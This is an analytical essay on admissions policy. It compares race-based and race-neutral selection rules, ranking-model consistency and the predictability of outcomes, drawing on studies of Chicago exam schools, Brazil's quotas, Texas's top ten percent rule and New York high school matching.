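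Critics also object to how officials may interpret the averages. Garcia (2026), in *Washington Wants More Race Data From Colleges*, argues that the figures leave out the unequal schooling that shapes an application. She reports that more than 35 percent of Indigenous high school students attend a school with no college-level Advanced Placement (AP) courses, compared with about 15 percent of all students. The figure for Black students is about 16 percent, so access to a school with AP courses explains little in their case. But she also reports that in schools offering the same AP courses, Black students' enrolment rates are as much as 11.6 percentage points lower than their peers'. She also cites an experiment in which school counsellors were less likely to recommend Black girls for AP Calculus, even though the transcripts showed identical preparation.

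Garcia also objects to broad categories such as "Hispanic or Latino", which combine groups with different histories. An average for the whole category can stay the same while one of those groups gains places and another loses them.

Her evidence helps explain why averages may differ before anyone applies to college. It does not show whether a particular college gives applicants of one race an advantage, which is what federal officials want to know. Both sides could therefore be right, because a gap in test scores may reflect unequal schooling, a racial preference or both, and no one can tell which from the averages alone.

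Even complete records of individual applicants would not show how consistently a ranking model treats them, because each record contains the result of only one model. To measure self-consistency, officials would need the college's training data and the exact procedure it used to build the model. They could then retrain the model and see which applicants moved into or out of the top pool.

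## Which ways of changing representation keep individuals in order?

If a college may consider group membership, it can raise a group's share of the top pool without changing the order of applicants within any group. Since 2023, American colleges have not been allowed to do this with race. They may still use stand-ins such as neighbourhood or class rank, but these usually rank some applicants below lower-scoring ones from the same group.

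### Four rules, ten applicants

Suppose ten applicants compete for four places. Six belong to group A and four to group B, and three of the ten live in a poorer neighbourhood. The college wants two of the places to go to group B.

| Group A | Score | Group B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 97 | B1 | 91 |
| A2 | 92 | B2 | 87 |
| A3 | 90 | B3 (poorer neighbourhood) | 84 |
| A4 (poorer neighbourhood) | 85 | B4 (poorer neighbourhood) | 83 |
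| A5 | 80 | | |
| A6 | 75 | | |

Within-group order is the order of applicants from the same group relative to one another. A rule keeps it if, of any two such applicants, the higher scorer has at least as good a chance of a place:

if sᵢ > sⱼ and i and j belong to the same group, then pᵢ ≥ pⱼ

Here s is an applicant's score and p the chance of selection. Four rules give these results:

| Rule | Selected | Places for group B | Average score | Keeps within-group order? |
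|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the group label and rank by score | A1, A2, A3, B1 | 1 | 92.5 | Yes |
| Cutoff of 92 for group A and 87 for group B | A1, A2, B1, B2 | 2 | 91.8 | Yes |
| One place reserved for group B, filled last | A1, A2, B1, B2 | 2 | 91.8 | Yes |
| Ten extra points for a poorer neighbourhood | A1, A4, B3, B4 | 2 | 87.3 | No |

Ranking by score alone keeps everyone in order but gives group B only one place. Separate cutoffs change one result by admitting B2 instead of A3.

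Bonus points can have the same effect as separate cutoffs. If every applicant in group B gets five extra points and everyone faces a cutoff of 92, the college selects the same four people. In *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection*, Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues (2020) compared bonuses and quotas with a policy that ignores group membership and changes how much each test or grade counts. The new weights apply to everyone and can reorder people within a group. Using data on thousands of applicants to a university, the researchers found that simple policies could admit more disadvantaged applicants without much loss in the quality of the class.

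With reserved places, the result also depends on whether the college fills them before or after the open places. If it fills the reserved place first, B1 takes it and the three open places go to A1, A2 and A3, so the reservation changes nothing. If it fills the open places first, B1 wins one of them on score and the reserved place goes to B2, which gives group B a second place. Both methods keep applicants in order within each group.

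Noda and Yago (2026) proved a general version of this result in *The Role of Precedence Order in Matching with Multi-Criteria Admissions*. When a college fills its last two blocks of places by different criteria, the whole class is at least as good by either criterion if the block using that criterion is filled last. Applicants who are strong on both criteria take places in the earlier block, which leaves more places in the later block for applicants who are strong only on its criterion. The result can fail when another block follows these two, or when rejected applicants set off a chain of moves among other colleges.

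The order in which schools fill blocks of places matters in practice. Public high schools in Hokkaido, Japan, fill about 70 percent of their places using examination scores and school records together. They then choose which of two smaller blocks to fill next, one favouring records and the other examinations. From 2028, schools in Osaka may fill up to half their places first by criteria of their own. By Noda and Yago's result, filling these places first rather than later cannot give those criteria more influence if nothing else changes, though officials might expect it to.

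The neighbourhood rule gives group B its two places but fills them with the group's two lowest scorers. B1 and B2 lose out because they live in better-off areas, and A4 overtakes A2 and A3 for the same reason. This is an exaggerated case, since different addresses would produce fewer swaps. A smaller bonus would also produce fewer swaps, but it might not reach the target. With four extra points instead of ten, the college selects the same people as it would by score alone.

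Such a swap can improve the order if unequal schooling lowered B3's score. But if the college trusts the score and uses neighbourhood only because it is not allowed to use race, B1 ranks below B3 for a reason unrelated to either applicant's merit.

### What a college gains by ignoring some of the scores

Economists worked on this problem long before the 2023 ruling, because some states had already banned racial preferences. *Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality* (Chan and Eyster, 1999) models a college that cares about the qualifications and diversity of its class. If the college may use race, it selects the best-qualified candidates from each group, but under a ban it generally does not select the best-qualified candidates from either group.

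A strict ranking favours the group with better average qualifications. A college can admit more people from the other group by giving qualifications less weight and leaving more to chance, but it then passes over strong candidates in both groups. In Chan and Eyster's model, a ban on affirmative action always reduces diversity and may also lower the average quality of admitted students. Where a total ban raises average quality, they found that a partial ban may raise it further.

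Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, used data on students at several selective colleges to estimate the loss from colour-blind affirmative action. In their analysis, a colour-blind college shifts weight from academic traits that predict performance to social traits that serve as proxies for race. They estimated that the extra short-run loss is about as large as the loss from ignoring standardized test scores. However, their data covered only enrolled students, so they could not observe the rejected applicants whom a different rule might have admitted.

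In *A Remark on Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, Ray and Sethi (2009) showed that a colour-blind college may do best by rejecting some applicants and admitting others who scored lower. In their model, the college has one score for each applicant and a fixed number of places. Only one strict cutoff exactly fills the class, and it gives Black applicants a smaller share than the college wants. To change that share without looking at race, the college must either hold a lottery over some range of scores or admit a lower range while rejecting a higher one. Ray and Sethi proved that, under weak conditions, the second option produces a higher average score among those admitted.

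The college cannot see an applicant's race, but it knows how common Black applicants are at each score. It therefore values a score θ at:

value = θ + k × b(θ)

where b(θ) is the Black share of the applicants with that score, and k is the credit that a known Black applicant would receive. The college admits everyone whose value is above a common cutoff. A low score can be worth more than a middling one if far more of the people who have it are Black.

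In Ray and Sethi's numerical example, 40 percent of applicants are Black, and the college admits a quarter of the pool and wants a class that is 20 percent Black. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a variance of one half, and they average 0 for Black applicants and 1.6 for white applicants. The credit k is then about 2.2 and the cutoff is about 1.98.

| Score | Black share at that score | Value | Result |
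|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1% | 2.03 | Admitted |
| 1.0 | 26% | 1.57 | Rejected |
| 0.2 | 82% | 2.00 | Admitted |
| −0.5 | 98% | 1.65 | Rejected |

The college admits everyone who scores above 1.94 and everyone who scores between 0.07 and 0.30. About a third of the Black applicants score between 0.30 and 1.94, and the college rejects all of them. Nearly all the Black students it admits come from the lower range, so each of those rejected applicants outscored almost every Black student it admitted.

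The next table compares this policy with three others. A race-aware college can set a separate cutoff for each group. A race-blind college that refuses to favour lower scores over higher ones can use a lottery. Here, it would admit everyone who scores above 2.13 and 14 percent of those who score between −0.92 and 2.13.

| Policy | Black share of class | Average score, whole class | Average score, Black students | Average score, white students |
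|---|---|---|---|---|
| No affirmative action | 1% | 2.26 | 1.99 | 2.27 |
| Separate cutoffs (0.81 and 1.90) | 20% | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.37 |
| Race-blind, two ranges | 20% | 1.87 | 0.23 | 2.28 |
| Race-blind, lottery | 20% | 1.75 | 0.15 | 2.15 |

All three affirmative action policies produce the same diversity, but the race-blind ones lower the class's average score by three to four times as much as separate cutoffs do. They also widen the gap between the two groups' average scores from about 1.2 points to 2 points. Ray and Sethi point out that colleges often defend affirmative action as a way to break down stereotypes, and a wider gap would work against that aim.

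The lottery keeps within-group order only in the sense that a higher score never lowers an applicant's chance of admission. An applicant with a score of 2 can still lose to someone of the same group with a score of −0.5.

A real college can learn only a limited amount from the example, partly because the gap between the groups is enormous. The average white applicant outscores about 99 percent of Black applicants. The proof does not require so large a gap, but the losses in the table depend on it. The college in the example also knows only one score for each applicant. However, Ray and Sethi cite a more detailed model by Epple and colleagues, fitted to real data, in which colour-blind policies also favoured some applicants over others who had higher scores but the same income and other non-racial characteristics.

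No college could announce such a policy, because applicants with middling scores could improve their chances by getting some answers wrong. Ray and Sethi suggest that colleges might approximate it by recruiting from two pools, one of elite high schools and one of largely segregated schools with weaker results. Within each pool, a higher score would still help.

### A race-blind predictor that misorders Black students

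The economic models take each applicant's score as given. A ranking model computes the score from many features, and without race as an input it may combine them badly for one of the groups. Suppose test scores and school grades predict college results equally well for most students, but grades predict them much better than test scores for group B. A race-blind model learns nearly equal weights, since most of its data come from the other group.

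| Applicant from group B | Test | Grades | Equal weights | Weights that suit group B (20% test, 80% grades) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 70 | 80 | 74 |
| Y | 70 | 85 | 77.5 | 82 |

The race-blind model ranks X above Y, although Y is likely to do better in college. A model that used only the test might misjudge the whole group, but it would keep the group's members in the right order as long as higher scores meant better results for everyone. The problem arises only when the model uses at least two features whose relative importance differs between groups.

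An opinion essay in Inside Higher Ed gives one reason why the same test score might mean different things in different groups. A student who takes the SAT once without preparation and another who takes it a third time after weekly tutoring can both score 1400. The meaning of that score differs between groups if one has much less access to tutoring.

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein found this kind of misordering in real data in the simulation mentioned earlier, from *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They used a federal survey that followed a national sample of eighth-graders from 1988 to 2000, and kept the 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. The public data had no SAT or ACT scores, so they predicted who would earn a college grade average below 2.75 using the survey's own tests in mathematics, reading, science and social studies, along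 with other high-school measures.

They built three predictors. One ignored race, one used it, and one first adjusted the high-school measures so that Black and white students had the same averages. They then ranked Black and white students in separate lists and varied how far down each list a college would go. For the same expected share of low grades, the class was 7 percent Black with the race-blind predictor, 11 percent with the adjusted one, and 19 percent with the race-aware one.

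Because the college draws from a separate list for each race, the predictors can differ only in how they order students within each list. The rise from 7 to 19 percent therefore comes entirely from better ordering within each race. The race-blind predictor's errors led the simulated college to reject high-performing Black applicants and admit lower-performing ones instead.

The size of the effect is uncertain because of the sample. It includes only 469 Black students, so a race-aware model has little data on how their high-school records relate to college grades, and some of the largest disagreements between the models may be due to chance. The students also left high school in the early 1990s. The mechanism is not in doubt, but a college would need its own grade data to find out how many of its applicants the mechanism affects.

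In 2020, Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan drew a general rule from this line of work. An organisation that cares about equity should still make the most accurate predictions it can, and should address equity in how it uses them. For a college, that means building one good ranking and setting a separate cutoff for each group, as in the four-rule example. Removing race instead changes the ranking itself. In the admissions data that Lee, Harvey and colleagues studied, it also reduced the number of applicants who reliably reached the top pool.

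### Chicago's exam schools

Researchers can compare the use of race with the use of a stand-in for race in Chicago, where the public school district's selective high schools rank applicants by a published formula. The schools admit students by a composite score that gives equal weight to an entrance exam, a state test and seventh-grade marks. From 1980 to 2009 the district used racial quotas that limited white enrolment. In 2010 it replaced race with neighbourhood.

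The district sorts about 800 census tracts, the small areas used in the national census, into four tiers based on family income, single-parent households, home language, home ownership, adults' education and local school test scores. Each school first fills 30 percent of its places by score alone, then gives 17.5 percent to the highest scorers in each tier. A school with 200 places would have 60 open to everyone and 35 for each tier.

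Students from the same tier therefore stay in order. The swaps happen between tiers, where a Black student from a well-off tract can lose a place to a lower-scoring Black student from a poor one. The same can happen within any group whose members live in several tiers.

Ellison and Pathak (2021), in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, studied the two most selective schools, Walter Payton and Northside, which together enrol about 500 new students from a district with 28,000 eighth-graders. They used applicants' real scores and school preferences to simulate who would get in under other rules. They found that a rule using race could have reached the same racial diversity with only about a quarter of the fall in average entrance scores at these schools.

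They also compared the tier plan with the most efficient way of reaching the same diversity. By that measure, the plan was about 26 percent efficient at Payton and 19 percent at Northside as a way to admit minority students.

Part of the loss occurred because the plan turned away many high-achieving minority and low-income students. It also admitted others with far lower scores than anyone a race-based plan would have admitted. The score gap between minority and majority students in the schools was wider than under racial quotas, as Ray and Sethi's model would predict.

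Surprisingly, the plan admitted fewer low-income students than a pure racial quota with a similar effect on scores would have. A tract's tier describes the neighbourhood, so a fairly prosperous family in a poor tract gets the same advantage as its neighbours. The district had chosen not to use data on individual families, partly because it doubted the data would be reliable.

Ellison and Pathak found that the district could improve its design by weighting the tract data differently and considering whether a student qualified for free or reduced-price school lunch. These changes raised efficiency, measured against a benchmark that uses both race and family income, from 28 to 44 percent at Payton and from 22 to 39 percent at Northside. Ellison and Pathak then used machine learning to search for more complex rules, including some that courts might reject, but these raised efficiency only a little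 more.

These figures depend on which losses the researchers chose to count, although they tried to err on the side of calling a plan efficient. The figures also treat the composite score as the right measure of preparation. If scores from poor tracts understate what students can do, some of the apparent loss is not real. The simulations also assume that families would not change where they live or which schools they prefer. Within those limits, this is the best evidence that the swaps in the theoretical models also happen to real applicants.

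### Brazil's reserved places

Brazil's quotas show that even rules based openly on group membership can put people out of order if they define the groups carelessly. A 2012 law reserves half the places in federal universities for people who attended public high schools, and divides that half by family income and race. Mathioudakis and colleagues cite evidence that the quotas increased the numbers of both Black and poorer students at large public universities.

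Under the original rules, each applicant chose one category and competed only against others who had chosen it. Aygün and Bó found in 2021 that universities could reject stronger eligible candidates while admitting weaker ones.

Suppose Ana and Bruno are both Black, come from low-income families and attended public schools. Ana scores 700 and claims every category that applies to her. Bruno scores 692 but claims only his public schooling. If many strong candidates claim the same categories as Ana, the cutoff for that group may be 710, while the cutoff for public-school applicants in general is 690. Bruno is then admitted and Ana is not, though she would have been if she had claimed only her public schooling.

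This happened because the rules split one group into several competitions and made each applicant guess which would be easiest, so the result depended on what other applicants had claimed. The quota itself was not the cause, since Ana would have come first with a single reserved block for everyone like her and Bruno.

Since a 2023 reform, all applicants compete first for the open places, and those who miss out then compete for the reserved places they qualify for. Applicants who score high enough for an open place can no longer lose it by claiming a quota. Filling the reserved places last also tends to help the groups they are meant for, as in the example with B1 and B2. But swaps could persist between reserved categories unless universities consider applicants for every category they qualify for.

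### The top ten percent in Texas

After a federal court barred racial preferences in Texas in 1996, the state used class rank as a stand-in for race. It guaranteed students in the top tenth of their high school class a place at any of its public universities. Many Texas high schools were mostly Black, mostly Hispanic or mostly white, so taking the top students from every school brought in students from all three groups.

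Texas's top ten percent rule keeps students in order of their grades within each school but not across schools. A Hispanic student just outside the top tenth of a very strong school may lose a place at the University of Texas at Austin to a Hispanic student with lower test scores who led the class at a weaker school. Ellison and Pathak cite research showing that some Texas families changed schools in response.

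Black, Denning and Rothstein studied the students who gained or lost access to the state's leading university. Those who gained access were top students at high schools that had seldom sent anyone there. They became more likely to graduate from college, and there was some evidence that they later earned more. Those who lost access ranked lower at high schools that had traditionally sent many students there. They tended to attend less selective colleges, but the researchers found no fall in their graduation rates or earnings.

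This result complicates the case for within-group order. If the student who moves up gains much and the one who moves down loses little, then ranking by test score did not give places to the students who would benefit most. A college that values the benefit to students might accept many such swaps. But the finding concerns a rule that rewards the best students at each school, so it would not justify a lottery or a bonus that reaches people with no particular record of achievement.

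### Order within groups and order between them

The obvious objection to separate cutoffs is that they keep order within each group only by breaking it between groups. In the four-rule example, A3 scores 90 and loses to B2, who scores 87, solely because they belong to different groups. If the groups are racial, the Supreme Court's ruling forbids this. A3 may also reasonably ask why order within group A should matter more than order among all ten applicants.

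Ranking by score gives group B one place, so any rule that gives it two must admit someone from group B over a higher scorer from group A. The separate cutoffs do this once. The neighbourhood rule admits the lower scorer and rejects the higher scorer in twelve pairs of applicants, six across groups and six within them. Once a college has set a target, separate cutoffs reach it with the fewest applicants out of order.

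People who disagree about affirmative action can agree that a quota lets a college use its normal process within each block of places. For this reason, *After Affirmative Action, Meritocracy?*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, calls a quota the most efficient way to reach a chosen racial balance.

Efficiency does not fully answer the objection, though. The legal question is why a college passed someone over, which the number of swaps does not show. A college may consider an applicant's address, which is why A2 loses to A4, but not race, which is why A3 loses to B2. An efficient rule for reaching a racial target also won't persuade someone who believes the college should not have one.

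Using race in prediction is easier to defend. The race-aware model in the simulation used race to interpret test scores, which changed the order of Black students relative to one another as well as their overall number. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, questions the assumption that using race to keep a model from being biased against Black people must discriminate against white people. Correcting an error about an applicant is different from granting a preference. *Race-Aware Algorithms* also reports a consensus among researchers that hiding race from a model does not prevent discriminatory effects and can make them harder to detect.

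The distinction makes sense, but an American college would take a serious legal risk by relying on it. Kleinberg and his co-authors wrote in 2019, when colleges could still consider race, that courts would be very uncomfortable with an algorithm that used it. The Supreme Court has since become stricter. The distinction is also harder to draw in practice, because a model trained on past admissions decisions would learn the old preferences along with any correction.

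Admissions systems can still lawfully set cutoffs for groups defined by something other than race, such as schools or neighbourhoods, and keep applicants in order within each group. Chicago's experience suggests that good data on individual families would reduce the number of strong applicants such a rule overlooks. Ellison and Pathak, drawing on earlier work by Fryer and Loury, note a limit to this improvement. As the stand-ins for race predict it more accurately, the rule puts fewer people out of order but becomes harder to call race-blind.

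## Does selecting for a balanced class make individual outcomes less predictable?

It can, because the decisions of a school that selects for balance depend on the mix of applicants, which changes from year to year. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, proved that no single ranking by score can always reproduce the choices of a school that ranks applicants in several different ways. In their tests on New York City high school admissions, prediction models lost the most accuracy under rules of this kind. The problem also arises with kinds of balance other than racial or social, such as when an orchestra needs enough cellists.

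### How other applicants affect a result

At a school that has 100 places and ranks by test score, an applicant who scores 85 gets in if fewer than 100 people score higher. An applicant with the same score can get in one year and be rejected the next, even though the rule hasn't changed. Dong and colleagues call this cohort-dependence.

Ordinary prediction models estimate each applicant's chance of admission from that person's own features and predict admission if the chance is above a fixed level, often 50 percent. Other applicants affect the prediction only indirectly, because the past decisions in the training data reflect the competition in those years. A college can partly correct this by ranking the new applicants and taking as many as it has room for, as a ranking model with a top pool does, so that the cutoff rises when the pool is stronger.

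The effect can be large even without any goal of balance. New York City gives eighth-graders an estimate of their chance at each high school program, and tells them that "high" means at least 99 percent. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulates what would happen if the city recommended good nearby programs to every eligible student with a high chance there. As more students took the advice, acceptance rates fell steeply among students the city had told to expect a place. The losses were greatest for those with few other good programs nearby. The researchers then limited how many students received a recommendation for each program. In a trial during the 2025–26 cycle, no program rejected a student who had been recommended it.

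### Two schools with four places each

Dong and colleagues describe a selection rule with two numbers. Instability is the largest number of existing applicants whose results can change when one more person applies:

changes = existing applicants who lose a place + existing applicants who gain one

Variability is the number of different accepted applicants who could lose their place to a single newcomer, depending on who the newcomer is. The newcomer's own result does not count towards it.

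Six people apply to two schools that each have four places. One school takes the four applicants with the best English scores. The other takes the two with the best English scores, then the two with the best maths scores among those left.

| Applicant | English | Maths | English-only school | Two-test school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95 | 70 | Admitted | Admitted |
| Ben | 88 | 72 | Admitted | Admitted |
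| Cara | 80 | 60 | Admitted | Rejected |
| Eli | 74 | 86 | Admitted | Admitted |
| Dev | 65 | 94 | Rejected | Admitted |
| Fay | 60 | 81 | Rejected | Rejected |

At the English-only school, any newcomer who gets in displaces Eli, who has the lowest English score of the four. Each time, only the decision about Eli changes, so instability and variability are both one.

At the two-test school, who loses a place depends on the newcomer's scores. Gus, who scores 92 in English and 50 in maths, takes one of the English places from Ben, whose maths score is too low to win one of the other places. Hana, who scores 50 in English and 90 in maths, displaces Eli. Each newcomer still changes only one existing decision, so instability is one, but two people could lose their places, so variability is two.

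Variability can do more than spread the same risk over more people, because real applicant pools lose people as well as gaining them. At the English-only school, replacing one admitted applicant with another strong one never affects anybody else. At the two-test school, if Dev applies elsewhere and Gus joins the pool, Ben loses his place and Fay gains one, although both schools would consider the new pool about as strong as the old. A rule with several rankings can therefore change more individual results when the mix of applicants shifts, even if the number of strong applicants stays the same.

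### When applicants complete each other

Under some goals, one new applicant can change more of the existing decisions. Dong and colleagues imagine a music department that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists and otherwise takes the most talented players. Too few cellists audition, so the department admits them all, turns away some violinists to keep the numbers equal, and gives the spare places to bassists. If one more cellist then applies, the department admits the cellist and a violinist it had rejected, and two bassists lose their places, so three existing decisions change.

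The chain grows with the size of the group the department wants to form. One newcomer can change five existing decisions if the department wants string trios, and seven if it wants quartets. In general, a group of n players gives an instability of 2n − 1, because n people lose their places and n − 1 rejected applicants are admitted with the newcomer.

A new applicant can change who gets in even if they are rejected. For example, a university might admit someone for an unusual interest, but reject both if a second applicant shares it, because neither then stands out. In theory, one new application could lead to a completely different class, so the maximum instability is twice the number of places.

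Instability stays at one exactly when applicants are substitutes, meaning that no admitted applicant would lose their place if another applicant withdrew. Echenique and Yenmez (2013), in *How to Control Controlled School Choice*, explain why balance can violate this condition. A school that wants equal numbers of boys and girls may admit a mediocre boy only because it has admitted an excellent girl, so he would lose his place if she went elsewhere.

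But they also show that a school can pursue a target mix and still treat applicants as substitutes, for example by reserving places for each type of student and letting everyone compete for the rest. The theorem of Dong and colleagues implies that one newcomer then changes at most one existing decision. Long chains arise when a college requires applicants to match one another, which it can often avoid doing.

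It is harder to avoid when a college wants balance in two respects at once. Çelebi (2023), in *Diversity Preferences, Affirmative Action and Choice Rules*, found that institutions cannot treat applicants as substitutes if they judge diversity without considering how identities combine. A college with two places might want one man and one woman, and also one person from a richer family and one from a poorer family. These are the applicants' scores:

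| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Richer family | 90 | 70 |
| Poorer family | 80 | 95 (applies late) |

Before the last woman applies, the poorer man and the richer woman are the only pair that satisfies both goals, so the college admits them. Once the last woman applies, she and the richer man also satisfy both goals, with much better scores. Her application changes three existing decisions, because the college now rejects both people it had chosen and admits the richer man, whom it had rejected.

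### What a single ranking can reproduce

Dong and colleagues' main result is that a model that ranks applicants by one score can reproduce a school's selections from every possible pool only if instability and variability are both at most one. A model with a fixed cutoff can reproduce even fewer rules. It can reproduce only those under which no applicant's result depends on the other applicants, and no school with a limited number of places has such a rule.

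The two-test school shows why. It keeps Eli and drops Ben when Gus applies, but keeps Ben and drops Eli when Hana applies. No single ranking can reproduce both choices, however much data the model has, because it would have to put Eli above Ben and also Ben above Eli.

Unlike retraining noise, which comes from changes in the model, this uncertainty arises because the correct answer can change even when the model stays the same. A college would not learn whether next year's surprise will be someone like Gus or someone like Hana by averaging many models or adding more records of the same kind.

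The theorem doesn't show how many mistakes a ranking will make. Ada gets into the two-test school whichever newcomer applies, so a model that ranked her first would be right both times. The researchers needed real applicant pools to find out how much accuracy falls in practice.

### The New York test

New York's eighth-graders list high school programs in order of preference, and an algorithm matches each student to one program. Most programs select by published rules, so researchers can calculate whom a program would have chosen from a different set of applicants. Dong and colleagues studied 199 programs that accepted some students and rejected others in both the 2021–22 and 2022–23 admissions cycles, each of which had about 58,000 students.

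The programs' rules differ in how many rankings they use. Some use a single ranking, by grades or by lottery. "Ed. Opt." programs use one ranking for each of three bands of middle-school grades, to enrol students of different academic levels. Programs of either kind can also reserve places under the city's Diversity in Admissions initiative, which doubles the number of rankings. Instability is 1 under all these rules, and variability equals the number of rankings.

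The researchers trained a simple logistic regression model for each program on its 2021 applicants, choosing the inputs to make prediction as easy as possible. Then they replaced the 2021 applicants with 2022 applicants in steps of 10 percent, recalculated whom the program would admit from each mixed pool, and checked the model's predictions. They applied the same rules to both years and tried every rule at every program, so differences between schools could not explain differences between rules.

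| Rule | Programs using it | Variability | Loss of accuracy as the pool changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | 75 | 1 | Barely any |
| Single ranking with reserved places | 20 | 2 | Larger |
| Ed. Opt. | 99 | 3 | Larger still |
| Ed. Opt. with reserved places | 5 | 6 | Close to the loss for Ed. Opt. alone |

Dong and colleagues show these losses in graphs and do not state them as percentages. They suggest that going from three rankings to six made little difference because variability describes the worst possible pool, and real pools are not the worst possible.

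The comparison also included some invented rules. Accuracy stayed about constant under a lottery with a fixed winning number and no limit on places. Accuracy fell more steeply than under the real rules when the rule paired students with high and low grades, which gave an instability of five.

The models became less accurate even for the 2021 applicants they had trained on. Those students' grades and lottery numbers had not changed, but some of their results had, because they now competed with different people. In ordinary prediction problems, adding new cases to a test does not make a model less accurate on the old ones.

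Chance differences between applicant pools seem to be enough to produce the pattern, even without a trend from one year to the next. When the researchers generated artificial applicants for both years from the same distribution, the rules with higher instability and variability still caused substantial losses.

When Dong and colleagues switched to gradient-boosted trees, accuracy also dropped sharply at some programs with only one or two rankings. This matters for colleges because the ranking model that Lee, Harvey and colleagues built uses the same type of model. Grades had risen so much by 2022 that more than half of the students fell into the top grade band, and the trees were worse than logistic regression at separating students who looked nearly alike. Low variability therefore removes one source of error but does not guarantee good predictions, because a change in grading can cause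 larger errors.

### Guaranteed shares or predictable individuals

These results suggest that representation and individual consistency do conflict, though more narrowly than "diversity versus merit" implies. Giving extra points and reserving places can produce the same class one year but different classes the next, when the applicants change.

The earlier ten-person example shows the difference. A1 scored 97, A2 92, B1 91 and B2 87, and these four fill the college's four places whether the college gives each group B applicant four extra points or reserves two places for each group. A fifth strong applicant then applies with a score of 94.

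| Newcomer's group | With four extra points for group B | With two places for each group |
|---|---|---|
| A | B2 loses; group B has one place | A2 loses; group B has two places |
| B | B2 loses; group B has two places | B2 loses; group B has two places |

Extra points create a single ranking, so everyone can see that B2 would be the next to lose a place, but group B's share of the class depends on who applies. Reserving two places for each group fixes the share, but then either A2 or B2 could be the next to lose a place. In this example, the college cannot both guarantee group B's share and keep individual results easy to predict.

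Çelebi and Flynn (2024), in *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms*, studied the same choice from the college's side. Fixed bonuses are best only for a college that does not mind swings in a group's numbers, and quotas are best only for one that is extremely averse to them. For colleges in between, they propose a bonus that shrinks as more members of the group are admitted. Using data from Chicago's exam schools, they estimated that this bonus would remove 37.5 percent of the district's loss from falling short on diversity, judged by the district's own apparent preferences. It does not restore predictability, because whom a newcomer displaces can still depend on the newcomer's group.

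This argument applies to any kind of group. Ed. Opt. programs balance academic levels, and in New York their rule reduced accuracy more than reserving places under the diversity initiative did at programs with a single ranking. A college that limits places in computer science and fills its other departments separately also has several rankings. Anyone who objects to social balance because it makes results less predictable has the same reason to object to balance between subjects.

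### What remains unknown about colleges

Dong and colleagues did not test college admissions. Their method needs a rule that a computer can apply to any pool, and holistic review has no such rule. Nobody has measured the instability or variability of a selective college's decisions. Both could be high, since admissions officers often talk about building a class, or most applicants' results could depend almost entirely on their own files.

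The New York models also predicted final offers rather than the order in which staff read files. A top pool can be several times the size of the admitted class, so many applicants who would narrowly win or lose a place may be well inside the pool. For them, an error in predicting the final decision would not change when staff read their files.

The New York study also did not compare race-aware with race-blind models. Its theory implies that if a college stops balancing its class by race, its decisions may be easier to reproduce with one ranking. That does not contradict the finding that removing race from the models made the ranking less consistent, because those models were still trained on decisions made under the old policy.

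Lee, Harvey and colleagues ranked the same applicants each time they retrained a model, so their measure of consistency doesn't account for the effect of who else applied. An applicant who reached the top pool in all 1,000 rankings could still miss it in a year with stronger competition.

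## Do unstable scores change who is admitted?

Unstable scores probably have little effect on who is admitted at the one university where researchers have tested this. In a randomised experiment, Lee, Alvero and colleagues found that showing reviewers the higher of two conflicting scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewers there could use the score or ignore it. Scores can matter more where they trigger a recommendation or an extra reading, as they do in Virginia's courts and at some University of California campuses.

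### Why reading order could matter

The ranking studies assume that a class can fill before reviewers reach the last good candidates. Reading order could then affect who is admitted even if reviewers judge a file the same way whenever they read it, which Lee, Harvey and colleagues accept is possible.

Suppose a college has 1,000 places and its reviewers would find 1,500 applicants good enough to admit, 900 of them in the top pool. If they read the top pool first, they admit all 900 and have 100 places left for the other 600. A good enough applicant is then certain to get in from the top pool but has a one-in-six chance from outside it. Some of the 31 percent of applicants whose membership in the top pool varied between retrainings could gain or lose admission this way.

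The effect disappears if a college reads every application before it makes any decisions. *The Impact of Letters of Recommendation on UC Berkeley Admissions* (Rothstein, 2017) describes such a process at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 2016–17 cycle. Two readers scored each application, and central staff chose the class only after both rounds of reading were complete, so no applicant lost a place by being read late. Lee, Harvey and colleagues did not measure how early the class filled at the university they studied.

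### Two models and a random draw

The experiment took place at the same university during the 2021–22 regular-decision cycle, a year before the applications in the ranking study arrived. Reviewers saw each of 19,545 applications next to the applicant's decile, a score from 1 to 10.

The researchers built two gradient-boosted models with the same features and method. They trained Model 1 on the 2020–21 applicants and Model 2 on both the 2019–20 and 2020–21 applicants. For each application, reviewers saw the decile from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from. Model 1 supplied the decile for 9,765 applications and Model 2 for the other 9,780.

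Scoring some applicants with a model known to be worse would have been unethical, but the researchers had two defensible models and could vary the scores by using both. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from 2020–21, Model 1 ranked the admitted one higher 86.9 percent of the time and Model 2 did so 87.8 percent. Model 2 had more data, but some of it was older and might have been out of date.

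The models nevertheless gave different deciles to 73.2 percent of applicants. The average gap was 1.49 deciles across the whole pool, and about one applicant in five had scores at least three deciles apart. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.75. Disagreement was most common in the middle of the range and least common at the ends. The two models' average scores were nearly identical, at 5.4822 and 5.4821, and each model gave the higher score in about half of the disagreements.

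The two models were trained on data from different years, so some of this disagreement reflects changes in the applicants and in the university's priorities. The thousand retrained models in the ranking study could not capture those changes.

### Algorithmic sensitivity

Lee, Alvero and colleagues call the effect of the displayed score algorithmic sensitivity:

AS = average of [Y(higher score) − Y(lower score)]

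Y is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 otherwise, and the average covers every applicant on whom the models disagree. A value of 0.10 would mean that showing the higher score raises the chance of admission by 10 percentage points. The definition does not require knowing which applicants the university should have admitted.

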